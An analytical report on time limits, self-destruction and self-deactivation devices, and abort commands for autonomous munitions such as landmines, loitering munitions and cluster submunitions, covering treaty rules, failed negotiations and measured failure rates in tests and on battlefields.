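# Self-Deactivation, Abort Functions and Loiter-Time Limits on Autonomous Munitions

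## What the limits are and what they are meant to prevent

An autonomous munition is an explosive weapon that, once someone activates it, detects and strikes a target without a further human decision. Landmines are the simplest kind, and newer kinds fly. Because nobody makes a decision at the moment of attack, armies, manufacturers and treaty negotiators have had to rely on other controls. Some are devices that disable the munition after a certain time. Others are radio commands that let a person call off an attack.

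Time limits on mines are mostly meant to keep them from remaining dangerous after they have served their military purpose. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the mine rules attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, a 1980 treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects), requires states that scatter anti-vehicle mines from aircraft or artillery to use, as far as feasible, types that deactivate once they no longer serve that purpose. Radio commands let an operator respond when circumstances change after a target has been picked, such as when a civilian enters the area. It is less clear whether either measure helps much against a weapon that selects the wrong target to begin with.

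### From launch to expiry

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, illustrates the stages of a loitering munition's flight. A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area searching for a target and then dives into it. The Harpy's targets are the radars of air-defence batteries. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which catalogues 24 loitering munitions from open sources, divides such a flight into launch, navigation, loitering and attack. An operator first picks the area, and the Harpy flies there along a pre-programmed route or by satellite coordinates. At some point after launch it arms, meaning its fuze becomes able to set off the warhead. Munition designers generally delay arming so that a botched launch does not kill the launch crew. Over the area, the Harpy circles while its seeker compares the radar emissions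 it detects with frequency bands the crew loaded beforehand. When it finds a match, it homes in and dives. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. If it finds no match, the flight ends when the fuel runs out.

The person who launched it has chosen a kind of target, an area and a rough period. They have not chosen the particular radar.

The loiter limit is the longest time the munition may search, set by fuel, battery or a programmed timer. An abort, which manufacturers also call a wave-off, is a command after launch that stops an attack. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the Harpy's manufacturer, advertises one for the Harop, a later relative with a camera and a two-way data link. The operator can abort an attack and then attack again with the same aircraft. A recall also brings the munition back for recovery and reuse, which only some designs allow. The Harpy's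 automatic break-off differs from both because it happens when the munition loses the radar signal, which the enemy's radar crew controls, rather than when an operator sends a command.

A landmine goes through the same stages with most of them squeezed together. Troops emplace it, it arms, and from then on searching consists of lying still. Detection is a footstep on a pressure plate or a vehicle passing close by, and the explosion follows so quickly that no one could abort it even over a perfect radio link. So for an ordinary mine nearly everything depends on expiry, and the vocabulary for expiry comes from mine law. Amended Protocol II has a term for each way in which a munition can stop being dangerous by itself:

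- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism blows the munition up after a set time or event.
- Self-neutralization: an automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it.
- Self-deactivation: the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

A munition's active life is the time from its activation until it can no longer strike. A mine with none of these features can remain active for decades.

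The difference between self-neutralization and self-deactivation matters when something breaks. If a neutralizing mechanism jams, the mine stays live, and a passer-by has no way of telling. A self-destruction timer has the same weakness. Self-deactivation happens when the battery runs flat, which doesn't depend on any mechanism working. This is presumably why the protocol's negotiators wanted it as a back-up to the other two. But it makes a mine safe only if every way the mine can explode depends on the battery. The protocol therefore bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, a trigger that responds to tampering, can go on working after the mine itself has deactivated.

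### Mines, missiles and drones

The usual reason for classing a buried mine with a radar-hunting aircraft is the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A mine fits if "select" can mean responding to whatever sets off the trigger. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agree that this standard definition covers landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile interceptors, but they consider that a flaw. They argue that such a broad class also includes combat dogs and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts propaganda at them. British military doctrine used to be much stricter, reserving "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, which neither a mine nor a Harpy can do.

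For time limits and abort commands the broad class is the useful one. Lundgren and Wood themselves allow that breadth may help with elementary questions of control and oversight, and "how long can it strike?" and "can anyone stop it?" are about as elementary as such questions get. Their own definition repairs another fault that matters here. It covers machines that can identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning", so that a weapon does not drop out of the rules by breaking down. A broken weapon is the one that most needs a limit. (The rules themselves are still in the making: as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports, the CCW's members agreed in November 2026 to spend two years on an instrument whose legal force remains open.)

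In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton calls radar-hunting loitering munitions a kind of airborne mine, meaning an explosive that is placed in an environment and responds to certain characteristics its sensors can detect. The comparison holds up well, but one large difference is that an aircraft cannot stay up for years.

Loitering munitions are related to both missiles and drones. A cruise missile usually flies to a location chosen before launch, as some loitering munitions can if the operator enters coordinates. A homing missile searches for its target, but only briefly. Atherton gives the American anti-radar missile HARM about four and a half minutes from launch to detonation, compared with two and a half hours of searching for the Harpy. A loitering munition usually launches with the exact place and time of attack still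 undecided, and a loiter limit narrows the range of possible places and times.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper can also wait over an area for hours, but it fires missiles and then flies home, whereas a loitering munition is itself the missile. If a Reaper's crew calls off a strike before firing, the drone lands with the missile still on its rail. Calling off a loitering munition's dive leaves an armed aircraft in the air that has to come down somewhere.

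### Limits that need a link, and limits that do not

Loiter limits and expiry devices are built into the munition and work whether or not anyone is monitoring it, but abort and recall require a working radio link and an operator who notices the problem in time.

| Limit | Where it acts | What has to work | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loiter limit | Search | Nothing, if fuel or battery sets it; otherwise the timer | An aircraft coming down with its warhead |
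| Self-destruction | Expiry | Timer or sensor, and the firing mechanism | Fragments |
| Self-neutralization | Expiry | The neutralizing mechanism | An inoperable munition, explosive included |
| Self-deactivation | Expiry | Nothing; an essential part runs out | An inoperable munition, explosive included |
| Abort | Search and attack | Link, operator's attention, enough time | An armed munition still in flight |
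| Recall | Search | Link, operator, and an airframe that can land | A munition ready for reuse |

A loiter limit sets when a munition stops searching but not what happens to its warhead afterwards, so the munition also needs an expiry device.

The operator's attention is harder to guarantee than the communications link. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate loitering munition, claims that one person can control up to ten of them at once in a coordinated attack. Bode and Watts worry that this arrangement may leave the operator little or no time to review each target. An operator overseeing ten simultaneous dives is probably also less able to abort any one of them than an operator overseeing a single dive.

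If the link fails completely, the operator can no longer abort the attack or recall the munition. The munition then follows its preset lost-link behaviour, which may end the flight or let the attack continue. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 paper on military uses of autonomy, describes systems in which autonomy takes over when jamming cuts off the operator, so that the mission can still succeed. The paper calls this "fail-safe", although it protects the mission rather than stopping the attack.

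Most manufacturers of loitering munitions claim to keep a "human in the loop", Bode and Watts report on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, meaning that an operator watches over a two-way data link and must authorise the strike. A munition used this way is not strictly autonomous, since a human makes the final decision. The Harpy is the standard exception because it can attack radars without approval. It remains unclear whether any army has used it in that mode, and IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s.

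The case of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, suggests that the line between supervised and autonomous attack can move. In March 2021 a United Nations panel appeared to describe it as having attacked militias in Libya a year earlier without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that the operator performs its missions in full, though before the panel's report it had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Outsiders have not settled what happened in Libya. But Bode and Watts seem right that some of these weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval, and that an army under pressure may come to use it. On such weapons, operator approval is more like a setting than a fixed property, and the built-in limits are the safeguards that remain if someone changes that setting.

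### Wrong attacks

A provoked engagement is an attack that someone deliberately triggers by creating the conditions that a weapon's sensors or rules respond to. Atherton relays a warning from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that an adversary could feed misleading data to a known type of loitering munition and make it crash away from its target, possibly back where it came from. A misdirected engagement is an unintended attack on the wrong object or place, caused by error or malfunction. For example, bad weather might blur the camera image, leading the recognition software to label a farm lorry as an armoured vehicle and the munition to dive on the lorry.

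An attack made in error and one that someone deliberately provoked may look identical from the ground. A time limit affects them quite differently, because an error can happen at any point in the munition's active life or after it, while a person who wants to provoke an attack can choose a moment when the timer still has an hour to run.

The limits might make a wrong attack less likely, smaller, or less harmful in its aftermath, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The most straightforward argument for loiter limits is that a shorter search gives a sensor fewer chances to match the wrong thing. But a time limit may also make a wrong attack more likely. A reader commenting under the Bode and Watts post supposed that a crew whose munition cannot return and is running out of fuel may prefer a doubtful target to a wasted weapon. The commenter gives no example, but the temptation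 is plausible.

A loitering munition strikes only once, so a false match by a single munition leads to at most one mistaken attack. A swarm can multiply the error. STM has described tests of the Kargu-2 in swarms of up to 20, and if every aircraft in such a swarm runs the same software and meets the same misleading signal, all 20 may make the same mistake. An engagement cap addresses this by limiting how many attacks a weapon or group of weapons may make without new human approval.

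Consequences are the hardest to control from inside the munition, because they depend on how other people or machines respond to the explosion. The extreme case is catalytic war, the Cold War fear that a third party would start a war between two nuclear powers and, like a catalyst, come through it untouched. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, grants that many thought the idea unworkable but argues that digital deception has made it more plausible. The scenarios in his shorter version, Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, mostly depend on deceiving governments. If weapons responded to attacks automatically, a third party could trigger them without deceiving a government.

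## Timers and batteries in landmines: the treaty rule and how it works

Treaty rules on expiry go back at least to 1907, when Hague Convention VIII (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) limited how long automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, could stay dangerous. Its drafters conceded in the preamble that they could not ban these mines outright. Under Article I, unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes when they have missed their mark.

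The one-hour limit starts when the crew gives up control of the mine, even if the mine has been in the water for longer, so a crew that stayed with its drifting mines could keep them live all day. An anchored mine that stays anchored has no fixed deadline. The powers promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", and to warn shipowners once the mines were no longer being watched. States whose mines could not yet meet the rules undertook to convert them as soon as possible, with no set date. The convention also applied to a war only if every belligerent had joined it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

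The 1907 text does not specify how many mines may fail to become harmless, but Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines, sets a numerical limit for at least some mines.

### Which landmines have to expire

Amended Protocol II covers mines on land, including those that block beaches and river crossings, but not anti-ship mines. It applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. It came into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the negotiators could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to the separate Mine Ban Treaty. Members of that treaty give up anti-personnel mines with or without timers.

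How strict the expiry rule is depends on whether the mine targets people or vehicles and on how it is delivered. An anti-personnel mine is "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. A remotely delivered mine is fired by artillery, missile, rocket or mortar, or dropped from an aircraft. Mines that a land-based launcher throws less than 500 metres do not count as remotely delivered.

| Kind of mine | Expiry devices | Deadline | Exemption |
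|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, remotely delivered | Self-destruction plus back-up self-deactivation | 30 and 120 days, with maximum failure rates | None |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand | The same | The same | Marked, fenced and monitored fields; up to 72 hours for some directional mines |
| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, plus back-up self-deactivation | When the mine no longer serves its military purpose | Applies only "to the extent feasible" |
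| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | None | None | Not needed |

The exemption for fenced fields limits where mines may be laid instead of how long they may stay live. A mine may stay live for decades if soldiers monitor the area, a fence or similar barrier keeps civilians out, and the army, before it leaves, either clears the mines or hands the field to another state's forces that accept the same duties. If an enemy attack drives the army out, these duties lapse until it regains the ground. This seems to me the weakest point of the arrangement, since the duties lapse when the mines are still in place and the soldiers monitoring them have gone.

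States have also stretched the exemption through declarations. In its declaration, which Verdragenbank reproduces, Russia says the state border may count as part of a minefield's marking where armed intruders repeatedly try to cross it, or where conditions prevent the use of troops.

For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the word "feasible" gives armies a lot of discretion. The protocol defines it only for precautions to protect civilians, where it means practically possible in all the circumstances, including military considerations. An army that says it had no self-destructing mines available has a plausible defence. UNODA's summary says mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must have both devices, but this is true only of anti-personnel mines.

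### Thirty days and a hundred and twenty

Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, and the two mechanisms together must ensure that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions as a mine 120 days after emplacement.

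If an army scatters 1,000 mines and all of them activate, the rule allows at most 100 to remain unexploded after 30 days and at most one to still work after 120 days. If 100 remain, the battery, as the back-up, must disable at least 99 of them, so it can fail in at most 1% of those mines. If the timers work better and only ten mines remain, the battery needs to disable only nine.

The percentages apply only to activated mines. A mine that breaks on landing and never arms is not counted, but a clearance team still has to deal with the explosive in it.

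The 30-day limit is also generous. The Federation of American Scientists lists self-destruct times of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days for American scatterable mines. Armies that expect to advance over the mined ground have their own reasons to want short-lived mines.

The second figure is much harder to test than the first. A manufacturer that tests 22 mines and sees every one destroy itself on time can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, it must test about 2,300 mines and find none still working at 120 days. The annex requires designs to meet both figures but prescribes no test for either.

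What does a limit like this buy? The United States, in *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for the CCW's expert group, proposed measuring the danger to civilians in mine-years, meaning the number of mines multiplied by how long each stays live. On that measure it claimed that the CCW standard reduces the risk by 99.6%. The paper gives no working, but the annex's own limits come close to reproducing the number. A thousand mines live for 30 days, and a hundred of them for 90 days more, make 39,000 mine-days, or about 107 mine-years. A thousand ordinary mines that lasted 30 years would make 30,000 mine-years, and 107 is about 0.36% of that. (Thirty years is the shelf life that the paper gives for mines in storage, so the comparison may come from there.)

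The calculation treats every day of a mine's life as equally dangerous and does not account for whom the mine hits. A farmer who crosses the field in the first week gains nothing from a timer set for the fourth week. Nearly all the benefit comes later, after the fighting has moved on and people return.

The annex let states declare, on joining, that they would defer the rules for up to nine years for mines made before the protocol came into force. China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine did so for both hand-laid and remotely delivered mines, and Belarus for hand-laid ones only. Hungary expressly declined to. On a literal reading, the nine years ran from the protocol's entry into force and ended in December 2007. That gave Russia, which became a party only in September 2005, little more than two years. UN Geneva (2006) reported that the parties discussed deferral at their annual conference in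 November 2006.

A state that deferred compliance still had to fit scattered anti-personnel mines with either a self-destruction or a self-deactivation device, and hand-laid mines outside fenced fields with at least a self-deactivation device. The negotiators thus made self-deactivation, which relies on a component running down by itself, the minimum for those hand-laid mines. The oldest designs, in which a pressure plate drives a spring-loaded striker, have no component that runs down, so declaring a deferral did not make them lawful outside a fenced field.

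### Inside an expiring mine

A mine that can meet the annex's standard is in practice electrical. Arming it starts its battery, usually a reserve battery, which keeps its electrolyte apart from its cells until then. For expiry, this means the battery's working life begins when the mine is armed rather than when it leaves the factory. After a short safety delay that gives the soldiers time to get away, an electronic circuit both responds to the sensors and counts down.

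When the preset time is up, the circuit sends current to a detonator, a small charge of sensitive explosive whose blast sets off the main charge. A footstep or a pull on a tripwire starts much the same chain, but a sensor triggers it instead of the timer. If the countdown fails, the sensors remain live until the battery can no longer power them, and then the mine is inert.

The United States paper compares self-destruction to an alarm clock, self-neutralization to a microwave oven that switches itself off, and self-deactivation to a torch left on. An alarm clock can fail to ring, but the torch's battery will run out, and according to the paper a mine's battery runs out reliably even when quality control is weak.

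It helps the back-up that faults tend to either shorten the mine's life or leave the back-up intact. If the counting circuit breaks, the battery still runs down. If the detonator is a dud, the mine cannot destroy itself, but that detonator can't set off the mine and kill anyone either. If the battery dies in its first week, the mine stops working, and some designs destroy themselves when the voltage drops.

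Why not rely on the battery alone, then? The paper gives three reasons:

- The mine would stay active for longer, up to 120 days instead of 30.
- A dead mine remains in the ground for someone to find and clear.
- Nobody can say exactly on which day a battery has gone flat, so a commander has no reliable date for sending troops across.

Self-neutralization avoids the last problem but not the second. It appeals to armies because soldiers can lift hand-laid mines, fit new fuzes and use them again. The United States thought self-destruction far superior for anti-personnel mines, because the deminer only has to confirm that nothing is left. The annex also accepts only self-destruction as the primary device for these mines. The paper considered either method acceptable for anti-vehicle mines, whose larger charges make a bigger explosion.

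The paper estimates that building both devices into a new mine adds less than $20 to its cost. Clearing a mine afterwards costs substantially more, so expense is a weak objection to including them.

### When the timer and the battery fail together

If the timer fails in one mine out of ten and the battery outlasts its limit in one out of a hundred, both failures occur together in one mine out of a thousand only if they are independent. In general, the chance of both is the chance that the timer fails multiplied by the chance that the battery outlasts its limit in mines whose timer has failed. That second chance may be far higher than one in a hundred if whatever stopped the timer also tends to make the battery last longer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

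A hypothetical example shows how much a shared defect can matter. Suppose again that the timer fails in 100 of 1,000 mines, and that in five of those 100 a single defect has both stopped the timer and prolonged the battery. Those five will still be live at 120 days. If the back-up fails once in a hundred among the other 95, about one more will be live, for a total of about six, six times the limit. Testing the timer and battery separately would give failure rates of 10% and about 1.5%, and multiplying those rates predicts only one or two live mines.

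The timer and the battery are obvious candidates for such a defect because the timer runs on the battery. *Pursuit Deterrent Munition Reserve-Cell Ammonia Battery Redesign Analysis* (Printz, 1991) describes the US Army's tests of a hand-laid anti-personnel mine in the cold. Some mines destroyed themselves too early. Others exploded after the latest permitted time, which is the dangerous error because people may by then think the field is safe. In one cold test during early production, one mine went off within minutes of arming and another went off late. The Army's requirement allowed one late mine per thousand. An independent team of specialists mainly blamed the battery.

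Printz's account shows that one weak component can make the clock run fast or slow. Printz does not claim that the mines stayed live for months, so this is not a measured case of the timer and the back-up both failing. But cold generally slows the chemistry that drains a battery, so one cold spell could plausibly delay both the timer and the point at which the battery goes flat.

Two details in Printz's account make me more wary of reliability figures in general. First, the same battery had shown no such problem in the artillery-fired mine that the designers adapted to make the new one, so a good record in one use did not carry over to another. Second, when late explosions first appeared, in Alaska in the winter of 1986–87, the evaluators scored them as "no tests" because the weather was colder than the mine's specification required. That may be correct procedure, but shared causes of failure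 are most likely to show up in extreme conditions, and a score that leaves those conditions out will make the two devices look more independent than they are.

Storage is another shared condition. According to the U.S. Army's *Area denial*, repeated desert heat shortens the shelf life of scatterable mines' batteries, while swings in temperature and humidity can weaken seals, warp surfaces and break circuits. Much of that damage doesn't endanger civilians because the mine never works. The concern is a mine whose timer has deteriorated but whose sensors and battery still work.

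The United States claimed in its 2002 paper that self-deactivation "always works". I think that goes too far, because every battery eventually goes flat, but the treaty's test is whether it does so within 120 days. The annex limits how many mines may still function after both devices should have worked, which is a better measure than multiplying the devices' separate failure rates. A manufacturer that has only tested each device separately has not yet shown that it meets that limit.

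### The failed talks on anti-vehicle mines

The technology for anti-vehicle mines is the same, as the United States repeatedly argued. The dispute was over whether armies should have to use it. In its 2002 paper, the US delegation quoted a Reuters report from a few days earlier about a mine that had killed 13 bus passengers in the Afghan province of Bamiyan. Villagers had told the driver to take a detour because of mines left from years of fighting. Expiry can prevent this kind of misdirected engagement.

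According to Arms Control Today's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, the United States and Denmark had started the effort in 2001. The State Department's International Information Programs reported that their proposed protocol would have prohibited remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines unless they had a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, with no exception for cases where this was not feasible. Later drafts also covered hand-laid mines outside marked areas.

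By 2006, the mines' active life and whether metal detectors could find them were the two issues blocking agreement. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts laid out three options in its *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006). States could accept binding limits, sign a protocol with optional limits and each declare whether they accepted them, or put the limits in an annex of voluntary best practices.

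Many delegations wanted binding limits. Opponents argued that such limits would impair essential national defence for marginal gains, since anti-vehicle mines did little humanitarian harm. Some delegations saw the optional version as a promising compromise, but others disliked having optional provisions in a protocol that states were already free not to join. Arms Control Today names Russia and China as the most notable opponents.

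The arguments about humanitarian impact probably reflected a difference in how armies expect to fight. According to the US paper, scattered mines must remove themselves because friendly forces may need to cross the same ground within hours or days. A state that plans to hold a long border has no such need, and if its mines expired after 45 days, it would have to replace them every 45 days.

The draft required mines to self-destruct or self-neutralize within 45 days of arming, with no more than 10% failing to do so, and no more than one in a thousand still able to function after 120 days. The version with voluntary best practices added a 90% confidence level to the first requirement, but a footnote left the assessment of reliability to each state's discretion, so a government could have certified its own mines using any tests it chose.

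The draft also addressed what sets the mine off, which expiry does not. It sorted sensors by how easily a person could trigger them by accident. It advised against tripwires, and against tilt rods unless designers could keep a person from setting them off. It recommended that infrared and magnetic sensors match the signature of the intended target. These measures reduce attacks on the wrong targets while the mine is active. They stayed in the draft as best practice, alongside a rival text that mentioned no particular sensors.

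The effort collapsed at the CCW's review conference in November 2006. According to a United Nations summary record, Canada described an impasse and called for immediate negotiations on a binding protocol with reasonable limits on active life. Another United Nations record shows that South Korea regretted at the close that states "were not really even willing to negotiate". The conference did not extend the talks but set aside up to two days for the subject in 2007. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought* reports that the United States said it was "deeply disappointed" and, on the same day, joined Australia and Denmark in announcing a voluntary declaration with the key elements of the failed protocol. *Landmines*, by the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, lists eleven states that supported the declaration, most of them in Europe.

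States disagreed even about vocabulary. *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons*, by the British weapons-law group Article 36, notes that some states endorsed a declaration on "anti-vehicle mines" while others insisted on "mines other than anti-personnel mines". *MOTAPM Meeting Report* (2016), by the Geneva demining centre GICHD, shows that there was still no specific international action ten years later. Some armies have acted on their own. The United States told the OSCE, the European security organisation, that its forces no longer used any landmines, anti-personnel or anti-vehicle, without self-destruction and self-deactivation. Its submission cites a legal manual updated in July 2023.

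### The exemption for cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, uses the same two devices in a different way. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters explosive submunitions, many of which may fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The convention bans them. But Article 2(2)(c) excludes from the ban any munition that meets all five of these conditions:

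- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Unlike the mine rules, this list sets no deadline or maximum failure rate. A submunition would satisfy the last two conditions even if its timer and battery were both bad. The drafters instead relied on keeping the number of submunitions small. If one in ten failed, a shell with nine submunitions would leave about one on the ground, while an older cluster bomb with several hundred would leave dozens.

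A submunition that detects and engages its own target is an autonomous munition. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two such submunitions, which descend over an area, scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at any they find. For such weapons, the condition on numbers is a built-in cap on engagements, so one shell can make at most nine attacks, whatever its sensors detect. The conditions on self-destruction and self-deactivation deal with submunitions that find no target.

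None of the five conditions requires a submunition to identify its target correctly. A lorry with a hot engine is also a single target object, and a submunition that mistook it for a tank would strike it within seconds of release, long before any timer or battery could stop the attack.

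## How often self-destruction and self-deactivation fail

The US Department of Defense claims that its mines are far more reliable than the CCW requires. Its mine programme office puts self-destruction at 99.99% reliable and the battery back-up at more than 99.999%. Both figures appear in *Military Operations* (2002), a study of mines in the 1991 Gulf War by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO also obtained a clearance contractor's counts from Kuwait, which are very hard to reconcile with the department's figures.

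### Results on the proving ground

The programme office reports that in 14 years of proving-ground tests, none of almost 67,000 self-destructing anti-tank and anti-personnel mines was live afterwards. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about one in 22,000, at least for mines that land in the same conditions. That is less than a twentieth of the CCW's limit of one in a thousand.

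The tests are much weaker evidence for the battery figure. The battery matters only when the timer fails, and if one timer in 10,000 fails, that happened in about seven of the 67,000 mines. Seven cases are too few to establish a battery failure rate of one in 100,000. The office may have tested batteries separately, but GAO mentions no such tests.

According to the Army's 1998 field manual, which GAO quotes, 2 to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the programme office's rate. The manual requires soldiers to treat any mine they find after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance. Part of the gap is probably because the programme office counted only mines that were still live, while the Army may also have counted mines that broke on landing or never armed, since soldiers still have to deal with them.

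Other test records that the department gave GAO show more trouble:

| Mine system | Result |
|---|---|
| Volcano, scattered from vehicles or helicopters | 66 of 564 mines failed, including 1 dud that could explode, 24 that never armed, 6 that exploded early and 1 that exploded late |
| RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery | Over 7% duds with the short timer, over 10% with the long one |
| ADAM, an anti-personnel mine fired by artillery | One lot failed, and the Army suspended it |
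| Gator, a mix of both kinds dropped by aircraft | 7 dispenser failures in 58 tests; 99% of the mines survived landing, and of those 97% of the anti-tank and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed |
| SLAM, a small hand-laid munition | Did not self-destruct at the selected time |

One Gator anti-tank mine did not explode when something triggered it, but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

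The Defense Department told GAO that all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruction and self-deactivation design. If so, it makes sense to pool tests of different mines, but GAO concluded that a fault in one system could also be present in the others.

### What clearance crews found in Kuwait

American forces reported scattering about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators. At the department's failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait paid to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors, reported finding 1,977.

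The department objected that CMS had misidentified some of the mines. The company listed 746 RAAMs, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve that discrepancy, and it did not examine the evidence behind CMS's report. But Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company would have gained nothing by inflating its count. The department's mine programme manager visited the operation in 1992 and thought its records were thorough and accurate. The Army later used the same counts to estimate the cost of clearing a battlefield.

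Even if every RAAM on the list was a mistake, CMS still found 1,046 Gators, which is 0.9% of the 116,770 that the services reported dropping anywhere in the war. That is 90 times the claimed rate, without counting any duds in the other six sectors and in Iraq. Some of the department's experts speculated that American forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded. But the entire American stock of Gators in 1990 was just under 700,000, and if aircraft had dropped every one of them, 1,046 duds would still be about 15 times the claimed rate.

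The count does not show how many of these mines could still have exploded under someone's foot. Former CMS staff told GAO that the mines could have been hazardous and that their teams had treated them as such, but careful deminers treat any dud as hazardous. The Kuwait count is therefore strong evidence against 99.99% as a figure for mines in use, but weak evidence about whether the batteries had run down. Some CMS staff also believed they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and suspected the desert heat. The batteries should have been flat for months by then, but heat can set off an explosive even when the battery is flat.

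The services attributed none of their 81 mine casualties to American mines. In many other cases they could not identify the weapon.

### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

The best field measurements are for the M85, an Israeli artillery bomblet that should explode on landing. If it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off 15 seconds after arming. Users claimed failure rates below 1%, and the British Ministry of Defence assumed 0.74% when it fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003. A Norwegian bomb-disposal officer who worked there remembered two or three duds, and sometimes four, from each shell of 49 bomblets, which would be a failure rate of 4 to 8%.

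King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, had better data from southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblet the year before. Israel did not release its firing records, so the researchers worked out the number of bomblets from the empty shells and shell bases on the ground. Search teams then cleared the sites, on and below the surface. Three sites gave firm figures:

| Site | Bomblets released | Duds found | Failure rate |
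|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These sites entered the study because someone had reported unexploded bomblets there, so a strike that left none would never have appeared. This biases the rate upwards, and the researchers did not present 10% as an average for the whole war. But selection is unlikely to explain the result. At a 1% failure rate, about every second shell would leave a dud, and three shells would be very unlikely to leave 17 between them. The study also left out shells that opened too low or not at all, which at Bafliyah accounted for another 43 duds.

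In one of the tests that had made the M85 look so reliable, held in Norway in 2006, testers fired 9,408 of the bomblets onto hard, flat gravel and found 104 duds, or 1.11%. The self-destruct device contributed very little to this low rate. It set off only 26 bomblets and failed in nine others that had armed, or about a quarter of the 35 in which it was tested. The other 95 duds had never armed, and the device cannot work in an unarmed M85. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38%.

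### Why the field is worse

A munition that never arms usually never starts its timer either. The M85 bomblet arms through a series of small mechanical steps that depend on the shell's spin and on a ribbon that unfurls in the air. King and colleagues found fuzes that neighbouring bomblets had crushed as they left the shell, and ribbons that had torn off. Too much spin also broke parts, and in Norway the failure rate rose to 1.47% at the strongest propellant charge. The M85's impact fuze and self-destruct device shared one detonator, so a dud detonator disabled both even when the bomblet had armed properly.

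Scatterable mines also have problems that depend on how and where they land. RAAM and ADAM mines will not arm unless they come to rest within 30 seconds of impact. Between 5 and 15% of scatterable mines land on their edges. They break on concrete and asphalt, and can sink into soft sand, mud and snow.

Applying test results for bomblets to mines, or the reverse, is risky because the ground affects them differently. On a hard surface, a bomblet's impact fuze works and its self-destruct timer is hardly needed. The gravel in Norway's tests was therefore close to ideal for the M85 bomblet but a poor test of its self-destruct device. A mine, however, can be damaged by a hard landing.

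Temperature and age add to the failures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) records a 23% dud rate for rockets cooled to −25°F (about −32°C) in testing. Their submunitions had no self-destruct device, and the Army had not retested the rockets at temperatures like those of the war. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze office, told a Red Cross meeting in 2007 that no test can adequately substitute for actual ageing. Ageing is becoming a practical problem for US anti-personnel mines. The United States last produced them in 1997, according to *United States*, a profile by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, whose researchers track the weapons for the campaigns against them. In 2027 the newest mines would reach the end of the 30-year shelf life that the American delegation gave the CCW.

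Crews under fire also make mistakes that testers do not, such as setting a fuze wrongly or misjudging the height of a slope so that a shell opens too late for its contents to arm.

### The mines that the treaty does not count

The CCW's limits of 10% and one in a thousand apply to "activated mines". Hansard (1996) shows that British ministers understood it this way from the start: five days after the negotiations ended, Earl Howe told the House of Lords that the rule concerned any anti-personnel mine "which is activated". (He also described the back-up as having to disable 99.9% of the mines whose timers fail. That would allow only one live mine in 10,000, ten times stricter than the text.)

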